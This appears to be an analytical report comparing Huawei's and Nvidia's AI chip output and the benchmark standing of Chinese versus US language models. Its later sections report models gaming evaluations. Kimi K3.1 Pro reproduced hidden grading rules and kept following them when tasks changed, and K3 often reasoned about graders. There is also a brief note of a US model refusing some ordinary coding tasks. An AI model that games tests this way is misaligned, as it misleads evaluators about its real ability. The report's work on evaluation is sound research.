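Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei, without more foreign memory, would make only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, a fifth of Epoch AI's total. The two estimates nearly agree on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks is enough for 240,000 950DTs. They differ mostly because Epoch AI also counts 750,000 950PRs, which have slower memory and make up 43% of its estimate of Huawei's computing power for the year. Patel and colleagues dismissed chips with slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PRs add to the supply for inference but probably do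 little for large training runs, so whether to include them depends on the question.

Epoch AI took the 750,000 figure from a press report of Huawei's plans. Its total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal, but this is weak confirmation because half of the total is itself based on Huawei's expectations.

The chip may also be slower than its specification. Huawei announced the 950PR with 128 GB of memory and 2,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, the card Huawei sells has up to 112 GB and 1,560 trillion operations per second. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a Chinese report that the card's memory bandwidth is 1.4 TB per second instead of the planned 1.6. If every 950PR runs at this lower speed, Huawei's output falls to about 800,000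 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of Nvidia's.

Timing affects the estimate for Chinese HBM more than any of these. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, and Epoch AI assumes it will reach that rate at the end of the year. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started before August, early in the expansion. These two assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of four. If CXMT expanded early in the year instead, Chinese HBM could support nearly a million 950DTs.

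Some analysts count only the fully domestic supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is inconsistent with Epoch AI's full estimate, since a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million. The claim is plausible if it counts only the 121,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM, since a hundred times that is about 12 million, which is half of Nvidia's output in 2026 and presumably less than half in 2027.

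Analysts agree that supply, not demand, currently limits Huawei's sales. The company admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

### From scarce memory to slow chips

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so for later years Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will produce 55,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, and assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chipmakers compete for the memory. On these assumptions, Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

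The share stays around 1%, but the reason for it changes:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. By 2028 China's memory supply has grown enormously, but Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic per gigabyte than Nvidia's.

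This result depends heavily on assumptions about chips that don't exist yet. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory. Early reports said one terabyte, and at that size the same HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips. Huawei plans to put 288 GB in the Ascend 960, its main chip for 2028 in the model. It could halve that and make twice as many chips with the same HBM, although this would put more pressure on SMIC's wafer capacity.

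Smuggling HBM would raise Huawei's output but would not close its gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's.

In the most optimistic scenario, Chinese companies increase their HBM capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This rough estimate relies on guessed specifications for the Ascend 980. Even that output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

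### Three to four years behind, chip for chip

The specifications of the two companies' chips show how far Huawei is behind. The speeds and memory of the future Ascend chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, which covers the plan Huawei announced in September 2025. The dates are Huawei's newer ones, which 董 (2026) reported in *华为全联接大会*.

| Chip | Release | Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | Trillion operations per second, 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
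|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | – | 80 or 96 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 4,900 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 | 14.4 |

The Ascend 950DT, which comes four years after Nvidia's H100, reads its memory slightly faster but calculates half as fast. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the 970, due in 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200. The B200 came out in late 2024, so the lag would again be about four years.

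The underlying problem is that SMIC lacks advanced lithography machines, which limits both the density and the yield of its chips. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only 20%. The 970 was nevertheless planned to be four times as fast as the 950, so other changes, mostly putting more silicon in each package, would have to provide more than a threefold gain. Larger packages fail more often and waste more good dies when they do. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages.

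In September 2026, Huawei brought its 960DT chip forward by three quarters. The related 960PR will be twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's work and was written after this announcement. It reports that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly through a design that favours low-precision formats. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to trail Nvidia by around four years until 2030.

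That seems right for 8-bit arithmetic, where the 960DT won't match the H100 until more than four years after the H100's release. The lag may be shorter in 4-bit arithmetic. If the sevenfold target applies to that format, the 970 would slightly exceed the B300, a chip from three years earlier.

Nvidia is improving its chips so quickly that the performance ratio between its newest chip and Huawei's can grow even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind. Epoch AI expects a ratio of about 17.5 in 2027, which equals the 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second of Nvidia's Rubin divided by the 2,000 trillion of Huawei's 950. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the accelerated 960DT.

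#### Stacking logic dies

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers hold nearly twice as many in the same area. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The first Ascend chip with this design, the 990, is due in 2030.

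Until then Huawei will practise on phone chips, which are small and run cool. It reports that its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit area. Large chips are much harder to stack, because both dies must work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate mentioned above, about half of stacks made from small phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Chinese factories have experience in packaging, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies.

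Nvidia will probably stack dies before Huawei does. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, which would give them nearly four times as many transistors per unit area as Huawei's Ascend chip of that year.

### When peak figures mislead

An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, warns that this omits other aspects of chip performance. Some of the omissions favour Huawei and others favour Nvidia.

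Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 directly connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 in one rack. At 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, the Huawei system has a peak of about 290 H100-equivalents, compared with 180 for a rack of Blackwell chips. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs.

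The next system, the Atlas 950, is supposed to link up to 8,192 chips. Each chip can send 1 TB per second into the network, slightly more than a Blackwell chip. But any two Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at their full rate even when all the chips transmit at once, whereas distant chips in the Huawei system share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of this congestion. The machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, one of the eight blocks in the full design, so it did not demonstrate the connections between blocks.

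Huawei has announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). In 2025, it had planned a system of 15,488. Huawei has not given a reason for the change, but it may have found that the largest systems are not worth the trouble.

Huawei's output is also closer to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's by bandwidth, compared with 1% by arithmetic. Assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI finds that the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

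Software usually favours Nvidia. In DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 910C achieved about 60% of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman, compared with the 76% its specifications imply. The effect of software varies a lot. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another, at the same speed for each user. Better software could therefore considerably improve the performance of Ascend chips.

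*刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its new network already raises model FLOPs utilization in training from 20% to 35% on clusters of 100,000 chips. This would yield 75% more useful work from the same chips. The 20% figure is believable, since utilization in Meituan's run was at most about 24%, but nobody outside Huawei has confirmed the 35%.

### One Nvidia chip in Ascend chips

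For someone planning a data center, the practical question is how many Ascend chips can replace one Nvidia chip. In the leaked investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly equated DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a ratio of four to one. Cunningham compared the GB300, which contains Nvidia's B300 chip, with Ascend chips and found that the answer depends on the work:

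| What one compares | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Peak arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training of frontier models | 8 to 10 |

The ratio is lower for inference than for training because Huawei is closest to Nvidia in memory. For the 950DT alone, Cunningham estimates an inference ratio of about three to one, with roughly the same energy use per token as the GB300. The ratio of peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic is about five to one, so a training ratio of eight or ten to one means that the share of peak speed Ascend clusters achieve is only 50% to 60% of the share Nvidia clusters achieve. These figures come from modeling, and no one has published a direct comparison of the two chips in a large training run.

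Liang's four-to-one ratio is therefore reasonable for running DeepSeek's models but too favourable to Huawei for pre-training. Even the memory ratio may be optimistic for now, because it assumes the 144 GB version of the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the chips shipping in 2026 have 96 GB, a third of a GB300's capacity.

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production includes 750,000 chips suited to training, excluding the 950PR. If it takes eight to ten of these to match one Nvidia GB300 in training, they could do as much training as 75,000 to 94,000 GB300s. That is still a lot of capacity for a few developers. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s.

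One customer could take a large part of the supply. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs there. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei is only part of China's supply. 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC for shipments of AI accelerators in China in 2025:

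| Company | Accelerators shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million |
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 116,000 |
| Cambricon | About 116,000 |
| All Chinese companies | 1.65 million |

The figure for Huawei is close to Epoch AI's 800,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Counts for the smaller companies, such as Cunningham's 142,000 for Cambricon, are less certain.

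Huawei accounts for about half of domestic chips by number. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of the computing power at 80%, which implies that the other companies' chips are much slower on average. If that share also holds in 2026, Chinese chipmakers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's share of the computing power were only half, the total would be 1.8 million, or 8%. But developers can't easily combine different companies' chips in one training run, because each company has its own software and network. The smaller companies' chips are more useful for inference and small experiments, which leaves more of Huawei's Ascend chips free for large runs.

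The table also shows that Chinese customers bought more chips from Nvidia than from all domestic companies combined, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia is different from comparing China with the United States. Exports could change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which China receives three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026. Chinese factories could not produce that much computing power in a single year until 2028 at the earliest.

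### Checking the estimates from orbit

Errors in production models can be hard to notice, so it helps to look for the chips themselves. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the machines inside can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. There were signs that three of them were running, including moving fans and water vapour.

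To convert power into chip counts, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contains the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

A rough check based on power use gives a somewhat higher number. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix systems use about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. If the three running buildings have three quarters of the campus's power, they could power about 150,000 such chips, equivalent to about 114,000 H100s. This is within the range, and data centers rarely use their full capacity.

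The images are only a partial test of the production models, because Cottier and Bye inferred which chips the buildings contain from Epoch AI's own sales estimates. But the images show that Huawei had room for over 100,000 accelerators. By August the campus would have held about 11% of the 910Cs sold up to the end of March, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, roughly 14 times as much as Horinger. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C and 600,000 910B chips. At their peak speeds, these chips total roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone.

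## Scores published by developers, and why they are hard to compare

Chip counts don't measure how good the resulting models are. The first evidence of that usually comes from the developer, which publishes a table on release day comparing its model's benchmark scores with those of a few US models. Chinese models tend to look closer to the US frontier in these tables than in outside tests.

According to the scores in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and placed the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

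Both results can follow from correct scores. CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek, 90%, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But only two of CAISI's nine tests also appear in DeepSeek's report, and the model did worse on several of the others:

| Test | Source of scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | DeepSeek | 90.1% | 91.3% |
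| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | DeepSeek | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | CAISI | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | CAISI | 46% | 63% |

The difficulty of the tests probably explains at least part of the disagreement. PortBench, CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges are all hard, so they leave room for a better model to score higher. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, where every model scored at least 90%, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. The questions in PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so the gap on those two could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. But the gap is nearly as large on the hacking challenges, which come from a public website (although CAISI estimated V4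 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks).

DeepSeek's conclusion was more modest than its table. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The estimate rests on reasoning tests, where V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2, then about four months old, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4. DeepSeek is less confident about agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Its internal evaluation of such work put V4 Pro close to Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The upper end of DeepSeek's range is only two months short of CAISI's figure, which comes from a statistical model fitted to many tests.

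### Which tests a developer reports

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on its product site, Kimi (2026), it listed 35 scores. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of them were for vision or agentic tests. A count of K3's wins against the two strongest US models shows why the mix matters:

| Kind of test | Number of tests | K3 beat Claude Fable 5 | K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 3 | 6 |
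| Agentic | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Vision | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 35 | 12 | 19 |

K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 54% of the tests, but that share would fall to 46% if each of the four kinds of test counted equally. Moonshot's list also had no serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that Epoch AI ran, K3 scored below a seven-month-old US model. Moonshot's announcement did say that K3 still trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

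The list changed within weeks, when Kimi published a model card with additional tests. K3 had the best score on a test of long documents, but on CritPt, a physics test, it scored 23% against 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the old scores changed too. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 84.6% to 88.0%, which cut K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3. K3's own score on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2% to 76.5%, enough to overtake GPT-5.6 Sol.

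A developer can also report a score on a sound test that no longer separates good models from better ones. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five models in CAISI's table scored between 97% and 100%, a spread of less than one problem, so a model could improve a great deal with little change in its score.

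This also helps explain why Z.ai and CAISI disagreed about GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old at the time. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But it rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

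### Scaffolds, budgets and repeated attempts

In agentic tests, the score belongs to a model and its scaffold together. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and decides how long it may continue. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, measured how much this matters by running the same models in several scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5's lead |
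|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 96.3% | 84.9% | 11.4 points |
| Terminus-2 | 96.4% | 92.1% | 4.3 points |
| The developer's own | 91.9% | 92.9% | −1.0 points |

Depending on the scaffold, the scores show either a large US lead or a very small Chinese one. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its models. Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, scored 75% in mini-SWE-agent but 44% in Moonshot's Kimi Code, perhaps because the current version of Kimi Code suits newer models.

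Moonshot ran K3 mostly in Kimi Code, Claude models mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. It took many other scores from leaderboards and competitors' announcements. Where it reported K3's scores in two scaffolds, they differed little, at 67.5% and 67.3% on the software test DeepSWE and 72.9% and 73.7% on Moonshot's internal coding test. The scaffold's effect evidently varies from test to test, so no standard correction will remove it.

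Scores also depend on how much work a model is allowed to do. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek allowed V4 Pro up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI used a different scaffold and limited each task to 500,000 tokens, weighted by type. V4 Pro scored 81% in DeepSeek's table and 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 scored 81% and 79%. Equal budgets can still disadvantage models that write more. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), K3 produced about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 63 million. A tight limit would therefore hurt K3 more than most models.

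A small difference in test setup can determine whether one model appears to lead another. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, K3 scored 91.2% with software that condensed its earlier work whenever the text grew too long. Without that software it scored 90.4%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score Moonshot copied from OpenAI.

Most current models also have several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much they write before answering. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 0.4% without reasoning, 27% at its "high" setting and 38% at its "max" setting. Opus 4.6 scored 35% at its own maximum, so V4 Pro beat it only at "max". Scores can't be matched by setting name, because one company's "max" may use a different amount of computation from another's "xhigh".

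Repeated attempts raise scores further. Moonshot reported ZeroBench, a visual reasoning test, as "pass@5", which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each question on each attempt. Its expected score is then:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

K3 scored 23%. Its single-attempt score could be anywhere between 5% and 23%, though it was probably above 5% because a model solves some questions nearly every time and others never. DeepSeek similarly allowed up to ten submissions per problem in calculating its model's rating of 3,206 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. Human contestants may also resubmit, with a penalty that DeepSeek included in its calculation. The rating is therefore a reasonable measure of contest performance, but it can't be compared with the share of problems a model solves on its first try.

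### Prompts, hosting and refusals

Z.ai supplied a prompt for mathematics tests that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, which is more than the gap between most of the leading models on the same tests. DeepSeek wrote a special mathematics prompt for V4 Pro when run at maximum effort. The prompt asked for a rigorous proof even when the problem required only an answer.

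How a model is hosted can change its score even when the prompt stays the same. Whoever runs an open-weight model must choose a number format, and shorter numbers save memory but may make the output less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers instead of the original 16-bit ones, as Z.ai also appears to do. It reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, so the shorter format probably did little harm. K3 is more sensitive to its setup. Moonshot warns that its output may become "highly unstable" if the scaffold doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it, so an outside tester could easily underestimate K3.

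Export controls affected one of Moonshot's comparisons. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent trains a small model, officially on Nvidia's H100. Moonshot used the much slower H20 when it tested K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but copied the official scores for Opus 4.8 and two other models. K3 scored 36.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 34.1%. The slower chip probably made the task harder for K3, so its lead over Opus 4.8 might have been larger if both had used the same chip.

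US models sometimes lose points because their safeguards stop them from doing a task. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 may take over. Kimi's model card reports that this happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. It lists scores of 42% for K3, 40% for Opus 4.8 and 35% for Fable 5.

On Moonshot's internal coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks. It scored 64.8%, compared with K3's 72.9%. If each refusal counted as zero and those tasks were of average difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the other 70 was:

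64.8% ÷ (70 ÷ 80) ≈ 74%

This would put it slightly ahead of K3. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on US models when it measured capability. That is the better choice for estimating what each country's developers can build, but someone choosing a model to use needs the scores with safeguards on.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for it. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, and had it continue the text. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% word for word. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any.

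This also explained why Qwen models had improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped the model recall what it had memorised. The untuned Qwen models also did much worse when the researchers put each question into the standard chat template, and part of the apparent improvement came from training undoing that loss.

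Other researchers have deliberately trained models on benchmarks to measure the effect on scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so a developer with enough good data could score higher without cheating. *Gaperon* (2025) trained some versions of its English-French models on test sets and reported gains of up to 17 points even on benchmarks left out of the training.

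Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied problems that are worded differently but have essentially the same solution. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in one training collection were such duplicates. Adding duplicates to training data at that rate raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, by 10 to 11 points, even on questions whose own duplicates were not included. Scores on related tests mostly stayed flat. However, the related test for MuSR was a weak check because it was so hard that the main model scored barely above chance.

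All of these experiments used small models, and the effect on a frontier model may differ. But ten points is more than the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

#### Recent Chinese models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese models that had only been pre-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an old coding test, with the official solutions, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%, DeepSeek's model 9% and Tencent's 7%.

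The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This method may understate a model's ability, since the model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the results show how much Chinese developers differ.

Moonshot announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. But Schaeffer and Räuker audited the model and found that in 23% of attempts, its output included grading rules that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests. When they changed a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule. The older K3's output never included hidden rules.

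*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of the audit and found signs of hidden rules on 14% of tasks for K3.1 Pro and 2% for K3. In one task, which asked for a four-part harmony, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Choir ranges are fairly standard, so it could have guessed them. The contrast with K3 and the persistence of the old rules are harder to explain as guesswork. K3.1 Pro's apparent lag of zero on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that Moonshot has caught up in command-line work.

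The same researchers also ran K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 software tasks and on altered versions of those tasks. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 84% on the originals to 68% on the altered versions, and V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%. The altered tasks may be harder, and the experiment included no US model, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to these two models.

### Whether US developers have the same problem

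Contamination affects US models too. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training data for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test on which the institute had reported results. The institute has since corrected the error. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which collects earlier findings, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as contaminated on six of seven multilingual tests and Google's Gemma 2 9B on all seven.

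The leading US companies probably have some reworded duplicates in their data too. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filtering methods that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, and none removed more than 7% of the duplicates the researchers had found. Outside researchers can't run the pre-training test on Claude or GPT models, because their developers don't release the weights. Chinese companies publish more of their models, which gives researchers more chances to find duplicates in their training data.

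There is some evidence that K3 is unusually focused on tests. For *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio searched models' written reasoning for words such as "grader" and "reference solution". K3 referred to the evaluation in 61% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%, the GPT-5.6 models in 10–14% and xAI's Grok 4.5 in none. K3 did this even in tasks that never mentioned grading. On most of these biology tests, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a model five months older. LatchBio cautions that other models may be less explicit about being evaluated. K3's runs with such references also tended to score lower, so the habit was not inflating its results on these tests.

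The documented cases at the frontier are worse for some Chinese models, especially ERNIE-5.5 and K3.1 Pro, but they don't justify subtracting a fixed number of points from every Chinese score. DeepSeek's model looked fairly clean in the same study that exposed problems with Baidu's.

### Making scores comparable

CAISI's method addresses most of these problems. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. It included held-out tests and gave all models the same scaffold and token budgets. It also first reproduced one of the developer's own results to check for mistakes in hosting or settings.

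Using the same scaffold for every model still favours those that work well in it. Running each model in its best scaffold gives a better estimate of what it can do, but the scores then also reflect the developers' engineering. *JFinBench* used both methods, which is more informative than using either alone.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its tasks include assessing American and rival AI. In CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, the best US model led on almost every benchmark, and the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". An agency that fixes its tests in advance can still choose subjects in which it expects US models to do well. Outsiders can rerun CAISI's public tests, but some of the largest gaps are on PortBench, which they cannot check while its questions remain secret.

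## Independent tests of mathematics and coding

Outside testers have found that the best Chinese models match the US frontier in some skills and trail it by up to nine months in others. The lag is short in web design and longer in research mathematics and attacking computer networks. Almost all of these results are for models whose developers used Nvidia chips or did not name their hardware. The main evidence on LongCat-2.0, a large model trained entirely on Chinese chips, still comes from its developer, Meituan.

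### School mathematics

CAISI's three sets of high school competition problems no longer separate the leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each set, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%.

Scores on the same tests still differed between models in 2025. On OTIS-AIME, the 30-problem set, CAISI measured 58% for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and 84% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, scored 92%. V4 Pro passed that score in April 2026, so Chinese developers took between three and nine months to match GPT-5 on this test. The range is wide because K2 Thinking and V4 Pro came out more than five months apart.

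High scores on old competition problems could partly reflect memory. The HMMT student tournament of February 2026 is a better check because it took place only two months before V4's release, which left DeepSeek little time to train on its problems. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, DeepSeek reported 95.2% for V4 Pro, 96.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but they suggest that V4 Pro really can solve such problems. However, all three scores are so close to 100% that the test has almost no room to measure a lag.

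The gap reappears on harder problems. On Apex, where V4 Pro scored 38%, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 61% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro.

### Research mathematics

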